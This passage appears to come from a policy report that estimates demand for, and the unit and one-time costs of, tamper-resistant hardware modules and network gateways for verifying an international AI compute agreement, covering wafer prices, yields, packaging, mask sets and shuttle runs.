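These numbers depend on a guess about the traffic entering and leaving AI data centers, and Cankaya lists the actual mix as an open question. Training one model across several sites would exceed the allowance by a wide margin, so he suggests random sampling for those links. Nobody has built the gateway. A software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, which is several thousand times too slow for the 100,000-GPU site. However, other groups have built hardware that performs the individual steps at over 100 gigabits a second.

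The biggest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Rerunning a computation may not reproduce the original output exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a prover could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, 200,000 GPUs at full load could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would remove most of this leak.

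The gateway is also useless if the prover can send data out of the building another way, such as by radio or by modulating a power line. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections, with parts costing less than 1% of the monitored cluster. For Colossus 1, 1% would be $93 million, about 100 times the price of its gateways, so securing buildings could use up most of the savings on modules.

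### The case for a device on each accelerator

A gateway does not observe the computation, and Cankaya and colleagues say their design blocks the export of results but does not directly prevent a covert workload. If an agreement caps the size of training runs, a prover could break it by finishing an oversized run and then use the model inside the building. A prover could also send out about a kilobit a day by faking hardware failures, which is too little to steal a model but enough for a short answer to an important question.

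Enforcement is another reason to put the verification hardware closer to the chip. A module that controls the only path into an accelerator can block instructions, so the prover can make a credible promise about future use. A gateway could at most disconnect the site. Because a gateway monitors a building, it would also stay behind if the owner moved the accelerators, while a module sealed in with its accelerator would move with it. The savings from using gateways also shrink at small sites, because a site with 500 accelerators still needs at least one gateway, as well as its own cameras and guards.

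The disadvantage of a module on each accelerator is that both sides have to trust the chip inside it. Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up on this. He points out that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Petrie and Aarne are more hopeful that open designs and scans of randomly chosen chips can give both sides enough confidence.

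The choice depends on whether it is easier to trust millions of chips or to seal several hundred buildings. Gateways look more achievable for an early agreement about inference at large declared sites. Limits on training, or promises that must hold even if relations break down, probably require modules further inside the site. Parties could also use both. Baker and colleagues recommend several independent layers of verification, and adding gateways to one module per accelerator would increase the device count by less than 0.1%.

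### Copies, spares and replacements

If both parties bring their own device to every monitoring point, the number of modules doubles. Cankaya's overview recommends building each tap from several devices with separate supply chains and comparing their outputs. For the facility that evaluates the data, it recommends at least three systems, so that the prover, the verifier and a third party each have one they trust. Extra devices are easy to add at a gateway because a splitter can feed them all the same light. Space is tighter near the accelerators. An NVL72 tray has four GPUs and eight expansion slots for storage drives, so two modules per GPU would need all eight slots.

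Some modules will fail. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Cankaya and colleagues convert this to one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or about 17 a year for every 100 GPUs. A module is much simpler than a GPU and should fail less often, and many interruptions do not require a new part. A 5% allowance for spares is reasonable, but there are no data on such modules. Owners would also want replacements on site. Cankaya gives the example of a pod earning $100,000 a day that goes offline when the device on its only outside link fails.

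Inspectors would destroy some chips to check for tampering. Testing about 3,000 randomly chosen chips gives a 95% chance of detecting a flaw present in one chip in a thousand. The sample size hardly depends on the size of the batch, so it would be a negligible share of a run of millions but almost a third of a run of 10,000.

A design flaw could require many more modules. If the flaw is in a fixed circuit, the parties have to replace every module. If they had installed 60 million modules and could make 20 million a year, replacement would take three years and leave none for new accelerators. One complete replacement every ten years would add an average of 6 million modules a year. FPGAs reduce this risk because engineers can often correct a design by loading a new configuration. FPGAs also make sabotage at the factory harder, since the saboteur cannot know in advance what each part of the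 chip will do.

### The demand formula

All of this except wholesale replacement goes into one formula:

modules a year = (annual shipments × share covered + existing stock ÷ years to retrofit) × modules per accelerator × copies per point × (1 + spares)

Suppose chipmakers ship 12 million accelerators a year, all covered by the agreement, and technicians take three years to retrofit the 25 million covered accelerators already installed. The parties would then have to equip 12 + 8.3 = 20.3 million accelerators in each of those years. With one module per accelerator and 5% spares, they would need about 21 million modules a year.

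| Where the modules sit | Modules per accelerator | Modules a year, one copy | Modules a year, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each accelerator | 1 | 21 million | 43 million |
| Each network card (ten per eight accelerators) | 1.25 | 27 million | 53 million |
| Each server of eight | 1/8 | 2.7 million | 5.3 million |
| Each 72-GPU rack | 1/72 | 300,000 | 590,000 |
| Each 256-GPU pod | 1/256 | 83,000 | 170,000 |
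| Gateways, one per 1,333 accelerators | 1/1,333 | 16,000 | 32,000 |

(These are estimates. The last three rows assume that every accelerator belongs to a unit of the stated size, so small sites would raise them. A gateway can stay in place when the owner replaces the accelerators behind it, which would lower the last row.)

An agreement is unlikely to start before 2027, and by then the stock will be about 30 million accelerators. Retrofitting them over three years would take 10 million modules a year, not counting spares. The next table combines that figure with the three cases for shipments in 2028.

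| Case (estimates for 2028, millions) | Accelerators shipped | Modules, one per accelerator | Modules, two per accelerator | Modules, one per eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 23 | 46 | 2.9 |
| Middle | 19 | 30 | 61 | 3.8 |
| High | 32 | 44 | 88 | 5.5 |

The middle case needs about 40% more modules than the round-number example. In the low case, demand would fall from 23 million a year to 13 million once the retrofit was complete, and almost half of the production capacity would sit idle. In the middle case, growing shipments would make up for the drop in demand within a year or so.

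The number of modules needed each year depends as much on the speed of the retrofit as on the growth of shipments. With 12 million accelerators shipped a year and an existing stock of 25 million, a one-year retrofit requires 39 million modules a year and a five-year retrofit 18 million. Cankaya argues that deployment should take weeks or months rather than years. Petrie and Aarne also want modules that can be added at short notice, in case countries have not spent years jointly preparing for a treaty. A six-month retrofit with one module per accelerator would require production at a rate of 65 million a year. Meeting the same deadline with gateways would require a rate of about 49,000 a year, so an urgent agreement would almost have to begin with gateways or with modules that the parties had stockpiled.

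### Exempting older chips and small owners

About 11 million of the 30 million accelerators in the stock shipped before 2025. Most of them will retire by the end of 2029 if accelerators last five years. Exempting them would lower the middle case for 2028 from 30 million modules to about 27 million. It would also leave roughly 6 million H100-equivalents unmonitored, about a fifth of the world's capacity in mid-2026, which is a large gap for a 13% saving.

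A threshold based on computing power works better. Exempting just the 3.9 million TPU v5e and H20 chips would reduce the number of modules needed during the retrofit by about 1.4 million a year, while leaving out only about 2% of capacity.

The agreement could also exempt small owners. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller activities. Good figures for the share of accelerators held by small owners are not available. If small owners accounted for 20% of both shipments and stock, the number of modules needed in the round-number example would fall from 21 million to 17 million, and each further ten percentage points would remove another 2 million. The proportional saving would be larger for gateways, since small sites need the most devices per accelerator.

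The exemption would give the prover an incentive to spread a large project over many small owners. Baker and colleagues include large, decentralized collections of chips among the things a verifier has to rule out. Someone would therefore have to track the exempt accelerators by other means, such as sales records or inspections.

### Three production volumes

The world's AI accelerators could need from about 16,000 to almost 90 million modules a year. Three volumes are enough to show how the cost changes over most of that range.

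Making 10,000 modules a year would be a pilot. After spares, that would equip about 9,500 accelerators at one module each (a single mid-sized data center), or about 76,000 accelerators at one module per server. It would also supply about 60% of the gateways in the table above, so the costs of a worldwide gateway programme would be much closer to those of a pilot than to those of the full fleet.

One million modules a year would be a partial programme. It could equip every accelerator that Huawei and Cambricon shipped in 2025, about 900,000, with one module each. At one module per eight-accelerator server, it would cover over a third of the accelerators that need equipping worldwide each year. It would also be more than enough to put two modules on every rack.

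Using the round-number inputs, equipping the full fleet with one module per accelerator would take 20 million modules a year. Using two per accelerator, or fast growth in shipments, could raise that to two or even four times as many. Fixed costs are such a small part of each module's price at 20 million that 40 million would cost close to twice as much.

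## What each module costs once production is running

Once a plant is making millions of modules a year, a small module would cost roughly $40 installed and a large one roughly $155. The silicon accounts for about $1.15 and $5.20 of that, respectively. The rest pays for packaging, testing, a circuit board, an enclosure and the labor to install the module in a server. These unit costs exclude design and masks.

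The cost evidence is best for the silicon, because foundries, the companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs, report their revenue and the number of wafers they ship. Packaging and enclosure makers publish much less, so the cost estimates for the later steps rely on stated assumptions.

### The price of a wafer

Foundries negotiate prices privately, but a few estimates exist. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University estimated in *AI Chips* (2020) that TSMC charged about $1,900 for a 65 nm wafer, $2,900 for 28 nm and $4,000 for the 16/12 nm generation. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* lists similar rumored wafer prices: $2,000 for 90 nm in 2004, $2,600 for 40 nm in 2008 and $3,000 for 28 nm in 2014.

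Company accounts give a more recent check. GlobalFoundries (2026), an American foundry that specializes in 12 nm and older processes, reported revenue of $6.79 billion on 2.345 million wafers in 2025, or about $2,900 per wafer, down from about $3,180 in 2024. 24/7 Wall St.'s *GlobalFoundries Q3 2026* (2026) gives $1.90 billion and 647,000 wafers for the third quarter of 2026, or about $2,940 per wafer, 5% more than a year earlier. These averages cover many processes and include some income from other services.

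The Taiwanese foundry UMC earns less per wafer. Statementdog's *聯華電子 (UMC) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the company's earnings call, gives revenue of 68.7 billion Taiwan dollars on 1.13 million wafers, or about 60,800 Taiwan dollars a wafer. That is just under $2,000 at 31 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar. Much of UMC's output is made on processes older than 28 nm.

*AI demand lifts UMC, VIS, PSMC revenue* (Chen, 2026) describes price competition in mature chips from 2023 to 2025, followed by broad price increases at Taiwanese foundries since the start of 2026. AnySilicon's *Semiconductor Foundry Prices Climb as Capacity Tightens Across All Nodes* (2026) reports that mature-node prices rose 5–15% between the first and second quarters. The Taiwanese foundry PSMC raised its price for logic, the kind of chip a module needs, by 10–15%. Its 45% increase, the largest AnySilicon lists, applies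 to memory chips.

More foundry price increases are coming in 2027. TSMC plans to charge up to 10% more for 28, 16 and 12 nm wafers, according to 丰宁's *晶圆代工业，集体涨涨涨* (2026), and the amount will vary by customer, according to TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026). UMC expects its 2027 increases to be larger and broader than those of late 2026, according to *多家晶圆代工厂，酝酿涨价* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. The same report mentions a rumor that PSMC will raise its quotes by 40%.

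The estimates of current prices below start from Khan and Mann's 2020 figures. The low end adds 5%, and the high end adds 15% for 2026 and another 10% for 2027. This assumes that the price war of 2023–25 undid the price increases of the chip shortage before it, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

| Process node | Khan and Mann's 2020 estimate | Estimated price, 2026–27 | Silicon per small module | Silicon per large module |
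|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 nm | $1,900 | $2,000–2,500 | $0.76–0.95 | $3.50–4.30 |
| 28 nm | $2,900 | $3,000–3,700 | $1.15–1.40 | $5.20–6.40 |
| 16/12 nm | $4,000 | $4,200–5,000 | $1.60–1.90 | $7.30–8.60 |

(The last two columns keep the die area fixed, so a chip on a finer node would hold more circuits. The next subsection shows the calculation.)

The rest of this section assumes a price of $3,000 per wafer, the low end for 28 nm. Some customers have paid far less. TrendForce's *SMIC, Hua Hong Reportedly Pressure Taiwan Foundries with up to 40% Discount* (2024) reports that Chinese foundries undercut Taiwanese ones by as much as 40% on 300 mm wafers. A 40% discount would save 46 cents on a small module and about $2 on a large one.

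### From wafer to working chips

Dividing the wafer's area by the die's area gives too many dies, because square dies do not fit neatly along the edge of a round wafer. Engineers often use this approximation:

dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The subtracted term, the wafer's circumference divided by the die's diagonal, approximates the number of dies lost at the edge. A 300 mm wafer therefore holds 2,827 − 133 = 2,694 small dies of 25 mm², or 707 − 67 = 640 large dies of 100 mm².

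Some of those dies will not work. If defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimeter, the chance that a die of A square centimeters has none is

yield = e^(−A × D)

At 0.1 defects per cm², a reasonable assumption for a process a plant has run for years, the yield is 97.5% for the small die and 90.5% for the large one. That leaves about 2,630 good small dies or 580 good large ones per wafer. At $3,000 a wafer, a small die costs about $1.15 and a large one about $5.20.

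These simplifications do not change the result much. Sawing the dies apart requires a strip of perhaps 0.1 mm between them, which removes about 4% of the small dies and 2% of the large ones. Real defects tend to cluster, which slightly improves the yield. A much higher defect density, 0.5 per cm², would raise the cost to $1.26 for the small die and $7.70 for the large one.

Very small orders cost more per chip. Plants usually process wafers in batches of 25, and 25 wafers at $3,000 cost $75,000. A pilot of 10,000 small modules needs only four wafers, so buying a full batch would raise the silicon cost to $7.50 per module. The parties would be left with more than 50,000 extra dies, which they could keep as spares or cut open to look for tampering.

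### Capacity

Even 20 million modules a year would be a minor order for the foundry industry.

| Modules a year | Wafers a year, small module | Wafers a year, large module |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 18 |
| 1 million | 380 | 1,730 |
| 20 million | 7,600 | 34,500 |

Twenty million modules would take about 630 wafers a month for the small design and 2,900 for the large one. UMC alone shipped about 377,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, it ships a year's supply of wafers for the small design in about 15 hours and for the large one in less than three days.

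UMC and GlobalFoundries together ship about 590,000 wafers a month, so making the large module would use less than 0.5% of their output. The module's share of world capacity, which also includes TSMC, Samsung and the Chinese foundries, would be even smaller.

Comparing the modules with total output understates the burden, though, because the parties would need capacity on one particular process. AllMind's *UMC Q3 2025 Earnings Call* puts the 22 and 28 nm share of UMC's revenue at about 35%. Those wafers sell for more than older ones, so their share of the wafer count must be lower. If it were a quarter, the large module would take about 3% of UMC's 22 and 28 nm output. On the same call, UMC put the capacity of its plant in Xiamen, China, at nearly 32,000 wafers a month. The large module would use 9% of that capacity, and the small one 2%.

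A six-month retrofit would require producing modules at a rate of 65 million a year. For the large design, that would take about 9,400 wafers a month, less than a third of the Xiamen plant's capacity.

Getting foundry capacity may be the harder problem. UMC used 85% of its capacity in the second quarter and expected to pass 90% in the third. Hua Hong, a Chinese foundry, ran at 102.8% of its rated capacity. AnySilicon says that new mature-node capacity can take two to three years to become fully operational, and that foundries are likely to favor customers with credible long-term forecasts. A treaty body with no order history would not look like such a customer.

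However, Evertiq's *Mature-node foundry prices set to rise as AI demand tightens capacity* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce did not yet see a severe shortage of 300 mm mature wafers in May. TrendForce expected the effects of TSMC's cuts in mature capacity to grow after the second half of 2027, around the time a module might enter production.

AI data centers are causing much of the squeeze. AnySilicon, citing the Chinese foundry SMIC, reports that a rack of 72 GPUs can need more than 16,000 power-management chips, or about 220 per GPU. One verification module per accelerator would add less than 0.5% to that count, though a module's die may be larger than a typical power chip's.

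### Why traffic inspection needs a bigger or finer chip

A security chip that stores a key and signs power readings needs little computing power, so 65 nm would be adequate. Inspecting network traffic needs much more, because the network cards in current AI servers typically carry 400 or 800 gigabits (50 or 100 gigabytes) a second per accelerator in each direction.

Neither encryption nor hashing is the main difficulty. A hardware encryption engine can process 16 bytes per clock cycle, or 64 gigabits a second at 500 MHz. Seven engines would keep up with a 400-gigabit link, and 13 with an 800-gigabit link. At 28 nm, each engine would probably occupy well under a square millimeter.

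Memory takes more room. A module that holds traffic for 100 microseconds while checking it would need 5 megabytes of memory at 400 gigabits a second. That would occupy about 10 mm² at 28 nm, assuming 1.5 to 2 mm² per megabyte. Holding the traffic for a full millisecond would take 50 megabytes and fill most or all of the 100 mm² die. The same memory at 65 nm would need about four times the area. Designers could put the buffer in a separate memory chip, but the parties would then have another component to trust.

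The strongest reason to use a finer node is the speed of the connections. A modern 400-gigabit port has four electrical lanes of 100 gigabits a second each, and design firms mostly sell circuits for lanes that fast on 16 nm and finer processes. Chips on older nodes commonly use lanes of about 25 gigabits a second, so they would need 16 lanes per port. A module in the middle of a cable has two ports, so it would need 32 lanes, plus converter chips to connect them to the faster link.

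A 100 mm² chip at 28 nm looks more than adequate for 100 gigabits a second, difficult to make work at 400 and unsuitable for 800. Checking only a random sample of the traffic would shrink the engines and the buffer, but the ports would still have to run at full speed.

A larger die or a finer node would not add much to the unit cost. Doubling the large die to 200 mm² raises its silicon cost from $5.20 to about $12, which is more than double because larger dies are also more likely to have defects. Tom's Hardware gives a rumored price of $10,000 for a 7 nm wafer in 2018, and at 10% above that a 100 mm² die would cost about $19. The larger drawbacks of a finer node are the one-time costs of design and masks and the smaller number of plants that could make the chip.

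The required size is uncertain because nobody has published a full design. Ansari notes that the published literature has not addressed how much a guarantee processor would reduce the accelerator's performance. Petrie and Aarne list low latency and full network throughput among their design goals. A module that slowed training would cost its owner far more than $19.

### Packaging, testing and key loading

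We assume that packaging costs 40 cents for the small chip and $6 for the large one. The small chip needs a few dozen contacts and fits in a standard plastic package. The large chip carries fast signals, which degrade over longer wires, so it needs a more expensive package with short connections from the die to a layered base.

Testing costs depend on how long each chip occupies the machine. At an assumed $150 an hour, six seconds of testing costs 25 cents and 90 seconds costs $3.75. The large chip takes longer because the machine has to test its memory and high-speed ports as well as its logic.

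Each chip then needs its own identity. The safest method is for the chip to generate its own private key, which never leaves it. A machine reads out the matching public key, both parties sign a certificate for it, and the chip permanently closes its test port.

If this takes ten seconds per chip, 20 million chips need about 56,000 machine-hours a year, or nine stations running 70% of the time. At an assumed $500,000 a year per station, including staff and guards, that comes to about 23 cents a chip. At 10,000 modules a year, a single station would be idle almost all the time and would cost $50 a chip.

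Silicon, packaging, testing and keys add up to about $2 for the small chip and $15 for the large one.

### Board, enclosure and installation

Each module's chip needs a circuit board. The small module's board would carry a power regulator, a clock, a little flash memory, a connector and a power sensor, at an assumed cost of $8. The large module needs a multilayer board that can carry very fast signals, along with more power circuitry and possibly external memory, at an assumed cost of $80.

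A large module that replaces the server's network card could reuse the existing optical transceivers, which convert between light and electrical signals. One inserted elsewhere on the cable would need its own transceivers, which the $80 does not include.

**The enclosure.** Existing tamper-resistant products vary widely in price. A shop's card payment terminal, which also erases its keys when someone opens it, typically sells for a few hundred dollars or less. The hardened cryptographic devices banks use can cost more than $10,000, partly because makers sell so few. An enclosure around the module alone, made in the millions, might cost $10 for the small design and $20 for the large one.

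Enclosing the accelerator as well would be a much bigger job. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the enclosure would have to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne want their device to work with both air and liquid cooling without making heat much harder to remove. Such an enclosure could easily cost hundreds of dollars, but nobody has built one, so the actual price is unknown.

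**Installation.** Workers can add a module to a new server on the assembly line for perhaps $5. A retrofit costs more because someone has to take a working server offline, and both parties will want to watch the installation.

Suppose a small-module retrofit takes one hour for a server with eight accelerators and requires one technician and two inspectors, one from each side, at $100 an hour each. The labor then costs $300 per server, or $37.50 per module. The lost hour of computing costs less. A $25,000 accelerator that lasts four years costs about 70 cents an hour. Cankaya uses $100,000 a day as an example for a pod of 256 GPUs, which would make the hour worth about $16 per GPU. About $40 per retrofitted module covers the labor and most of the plausible downtime.

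In the round-number example of 12 million new accelerators and 8.3 million retrofits a year, installing a small module costs about $20 on average. If the large module takes twice as long to install because technicians have to reconnect and test network links, the average is about $40. At one hour per server, retrofitting the small module would require about 1,700 full-time staff worldwide, more than half of them inspectors.

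Here is the whole estimate, with a range for each step.

| Cost per module at 20 million a year | Small module | Large module |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | $1.15 ($0.75–1.90) | $5.20 ($3.50–8.60) |
| Packaging | $0.40 ($0.20–1) | $6 ($3–15) |
| Testing and key loading | $0.50 ($0.25–1.50) | $4 ($2–8) |
| Circuit board and other parts | $8 ($4–15) | $80 ($40–200) |
| Enclosure around the module | $10 ($3–50) | $20 ($10–100) |
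| Installation | $20 ($5–60) | $40 ($10–120) |
| **Total** | **about $40 ($13–130)** | **about $155 ($70–450)** |

(Silicon comes from the wafer estimates. All other rows are assumptions. The totals add up all the low figures or all the high ones, so the true cost is unlikely to be at either end.)

Enclosure and installation cost about 26 times as much as the silicon for the small module and about 12 times as much for the large one. Even the lowest estimate for enclosure and installation is higher than the highest estimate for silicon. These estimates are $8 and $1.90 for the small module, and $20 and $8.60 for the large one.

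A 25% rise in wafer prices would therefore add only 30 cents to a small module, while an extra half hour per server during the retrofit would add almost $19 to each module affected. After the retrofit, installation would fall to about $5 for a small module and $10 for a large one, bringing their total costs down to about $25 and $125 respectively.

### Comparison with devices already on sale

The small module's chip resembles several existing products, including the trusted platform module, a security chip in many PCs that stores keys and records which software the machine started with. Distributors sell trusted platform modules for a few dollars each in bulk. That price includes the maker's profit, design costs and security certification, so $2 seems about right for manufacturing a comparable chip.

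Smart-card chips are cheaper, often well under a dollar, and the industry makes billions of them a year for bank cards, SIM cards and passports. They are also much smaller, and by the formulas above a 4 mm² die on a $2,200 wafer would cost about 13 cents. Twenty million modules would be less than 1% of that output, so firms already know how to load keys into secure chips on this scale.

OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design that Google started with several partners, is closer to what an agreement would need, because anyone can inspect the design. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend basing the guarantee processor on either OpenTitan or Caliptra, another open design. In early 2025 Google announced that the Taiwanese firm Nuvoton had begun making OpenTitan chips commercially, with Chromebooks as the first planned product. Neither company has published a price. The chip's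 design suggests that it costs about as much to make as other PC security chips, though a first product at modest volume would probably cost more.

The $155 estimate for the large module compares less favorably with the prices of existing products. Network cards that handle 25 gigabits a second often sell for $150–300, and cards for 400 gigabits a second for more than $1,000. These are retail prices for products with large profit margins and years of software development behind them, but a tenfold gap is hard to explain by margins alone. The estimate therefore fits a module for slower links better than one for the 400-gigabit links beside an accelerator. A module that replaced the network card would save its owner the price of the card, but it would also have to do the card's job.

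FPGAs set an upper limit on the cost per module. Cankaya's $885,000 gateway budget works out to $5,900 for each FPGA with its pair of transceivers, which would handle 400 gigabits a second under his traffic allowance. That is about 38 times the estimate for the large module, but the buyer doesn't have to pay for masks, which makes FPGAs attractive when the parties need only thousands of devices.

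### Cost relative to the accelerator

The table compares both modules with Epoch AI's estimated prices for four accelerators.

| Accelerator | Estimated price | Small module as share of price | Large module as share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | $15,000 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Google TPU v5e | $2,700 | 1.5% | 5.7% |

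On an H100, the cost of either module is well within the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne expect owners to tolerate in ordinary circumstances. On a TPU v5e, the large module's cost exceeds even their 5% limit for regulated hardware, although it is a smaller share of the owner's total spending, which also covers servers, networking and buildings.

Under the same limits, the money left after buying a module could go toward a stronger enclosure. An owner who accepts 2% on an H100 would pay $500, which leaves $460 after a small module. On a TPU v5e, 2% is $54, which leaves $14. Sharing modules helps cheap accelerators most. One large module for every eight TPU v5e chips costs about $19 per chip, or 0.7% of the chip's price.

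## Mask sets, design costs and shuttle runs

The estimates of $40 for a small module and $155 for a large one leave out the costs the parties pay once per design, including engineering, licensed circuit blocks, a mask set, security certification and reliability tests. These would come to about $15 million for the small module and $40 million to $55 million for the large one. The mask set has the best price evidence, but it makes up a tenth of the total or less.

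### Why published design costs are too high for a module

Gartner put the cost of designing a chip at $30 million at 28 nm, about $80 million at 16/14 nm and $271 million at 7 nm, according to a forum thread by rickman, Del Rosso and Larkin, *IBM unveils worlds first 5nm chip*. VBsemi's *Cost Allocation in Semiconductor Chip Production* (2022) attributes to Marvell a figure of $42.8 million at 28 nm, with no significant increase at 22 or 16 nm. Both sets of figures are second-hand, and they conflict on whether costs rise much between 28 and 16 nm.

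They also almost certainly describe large commercial processors. CDRinfo's *28nm SoC Development Costs Doubled From The 40nm Node* reports estimates from Semico Research, in which high-performance chips with many processor cores cost the most to design and basic chips cost less. Semico calculated that a 20 nm chip priced at $20 would have to sell 9.2 million units to break even.

Estimates for the same node can also differ widely. *Chiplet Cloud* (2023) puts the fixed cost of a 7 nm chip for running language models at about $35 million, an eighth of Gartner's figure. The estimate includes masks, design software, licensed blocks, packaging, server design and labor.

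Design cost depends heavily on the size of the chip. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) models it as

fixed cost = chip rate × chip area + block rate × area of each block + costs that do not depend on area

The chip rate covers physical layout and whole-system testing, and the block rate covers designing and checking each circuit block. The last term covers masks and licenses. *CATCH* (2025), another cost model, uses separate rates for logic, memory and analog circuits. This should lower the estimated design cost of the large module, because much of its area would be a memory buffer, which designers build by repeating one small cell.

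If Gartner's $30 million is for a 28 nm chip of about 100 mm², scaling by area gives $7.5 million for a 25 mm² chip. That would pay 15 engineers $250,000 a year each for two years, which is a plausible team for a security chip. The consortium that RISC-V International described took about two years to go from a definition to a prototype.

### Circuit blocks and open substitutes

The engineers could start from OpenTitan's published design, which includes a processor, encryption engines and tests for both. Adapting it would save license fees and some verification, the work of simulating the design before manufacture to find mistakes. Verification often takes more labor than the design itself, and engineers from both sides would want to repeat it.

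Even an open design depends on the foundry's closed libraries of standard gates, memories and input/output circuits, which engineers need to turn logic into a layout. Muse Semiconductor, a California firm that sells places on TSMC shuttles, says it can usually provide TSMC's libraries at no cost. The customer has to sign a three-way confidentiality agreement with Muse and TSMC, and a further one for the libraries. Inspectors who wanted to compare a finished chip with its full layout would need the foundry's permission to see the libraries.

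A few older processes avoid this problem because the foundry has published its process design kit, the files that describe what the plant can make. They include 130 nm processes from the American foundry SkyWater and the German research institute IHP, and a 180 nm process from GlobalFoundries. However, a circuit takes roughly four times as much area at 130 nm as at 65 nm, so a 25 mm² chip would grow to about 100 mm².

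The same problem is harder for the large module. The buyer would probably license the design of its fast network ports from a specialist firm, for perhaps a few million dollars, and might never see exactly how the ports work. No proven open-source equivalent appears to exist for lanes of 100 gigabits a second.

### Certification and qualification

Before a bank or government relies on a security chip, an accredited laboratory usually reviews the design and tries to break it. Many countries recognize each other's certificates under the Common Criteria arrangement, but China is not a member and runs its own scheme, so rival parties would probably need two evaluations. Prices are rarely public, so the $1 million allowed here for each evaluation of the small module, including the engineers' time, is an assumption. A certificate applies to one version of the chip, and a later change could require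 at least a partial re-evaluation.

Qualification tests whether the chip will last. A common procedure takes 77 chips from each of three production lots and runs them for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, at 125 °C. The customer also pays for test programs and for the testing machines' probe cards. An allowance of $500,000 should cover all of this for the small module.

### Mask sets

SemiAnalysis' *the dark side of the semiconductor* says a mask set costs hundreds of thousands of dollars at 90 to 45 nm and more than $1 million at 28 nm. *Photomasks*, a set of university lecture slides by Baas, quotes figures that AMD's chief technology officer gave in 2016: $2 million at 28 nm, $4 million at 14/16 nm and $8–10 million at 7 nm. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for a new kind of AI chip, uses a figure of $2–3 million at 28 nm.

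| Process node | Published mask-set prices | Assumed price |
|---|---|---|
| 65 nm | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | $0.5 million |
| 28 nm | $1–3 million | $1.5 million |
| 16/12 nm | $4 million | $4 million |

AnySilicon's *Semiconductor Wafer Mask Costs* says prices fall every year as a process matures, which would make the 2016 figures too high today. But the 2025 figure for 28 nm is no lower, so prices may have fallen only slightly. The assumed $1.5 million is a little below the middle of the published range, and $4 million at 16/12 nm is probably somewhat high.

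Mistakes that simulation misses can force the parties to buy more masks. New chips often need a second attempt, so the budget should include one. A mistake in the transistors may require a complete new set of masks, while a mistake in the wiring is cheaper to fix because the plant can replace only the wiring-layer masks. Either way the parties lose several months, because the plant needs about 12 weeks to make new 28 nm chips and engineers must then test them.

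### The bill for one design

Here are the one-time costs together. Only the mask prices have direct sources.

| One-time cost (estimates, $ millions) | Small module, 28 nm | Large module, 28 nm | Large module, 16/12 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, verification and firmware | 7.5 | 25 | 30 |
| Design software | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Licensed blocks | 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mask set | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Two security certifications | 2 | 3 | 3 |
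| Qualification and test equipment | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One redesign with a second mask set | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7 |
| **Total** | **15.5** | **42.5** | **55.5** |

(The $25 million for engineering is 40 people for two and a half years at $250,000 a year each. The redesign row adds $1 million of labor for the small module and $3 million for the large one to the price of the masks.)

The real totals could easily be half or twice as much. The estimate for the large module is higher than the $35 million in *Chiplet Cloud*, whose cost list does not mention certification or a second mask set. Making the small module at 65 nm would save about $2 million, mostly on masks.

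### How a shuttle run works

On a shuttle run, each customer pays for the area its design occupies on the shared mask set. TSMC says on its *CyberShuttle* page that this cuts the cost of a prototype by up to 90%.

Most small customers book through a broker, such as Europractice in Europe or the Canadian nonprofit CMC Microsystems. Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) lists seven TSMC runs at 65 nm, eight at 28 nm and six at 16 nm. Europractice also lists GlobalFoundries and UMC runs, which bring the total at 28 nm to 15. AnySilicon's description of 28 nm shuttles as very limited in availability therefore seems too pessimistic, although Europractice warns that several TSMC shuttles are "extremely loaded" and that it may have to start a waiting list.

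For the August 2026 run at 28 nm, customers had to reserve a place by April 27, sign the order by June 12, and submit a trial layout by July 15 and the final one by August 9. TSMC was due to start on August 11 and ship the chips around November 1. The whole process takes about six months, including 12 weeks at the plant. Time at the plant is about 10 weeks at 65 nm and about 13 at 16 nm.

The table gives list prices and what the two reference chips would cost at those prices.

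| Process | Seller | List price | Small module (25 mm²) | Large module (100 mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMC 65 nm | Europractice | €43,750 per 4 × 4 mm block | €175,000 | €394,000 |
| TSMC 65 nm | CMC | $8,324 per mm² | $208,000 | $832,000 |
| GlobalFoundries 28 nm | CMC | $12,093 per mm² | $302,000 | $1.2 million |
| GlobalFoundries 28 nm | Europractice | €12,430 per mm² | €311,000 | €1.2 million |
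| TSMC 28 nm | CMC | $19,806 per mm² | $495,000 | $2.0 million |
| GlobalFoundries 12 nm | Europractice | €27,500 per mm² | €688,000 | €2.8 million |
| GlobalFoundries 12 nm | CMC | $29,952 per mm² | $749,000 | $3.0 million |

(The CMC prices come from CMC Microsystems' *FAB Technologies*. Europractice gives qualifying customers about 9% off at GlobalFoundries.)

UMC sells shuttle space only in whole blocks, so a chip 5 mm on a side requires buying four blocks and leaves more than half of their area unused. A chip 4 mm on a side would fit in one block, cutting the price to €43,750.

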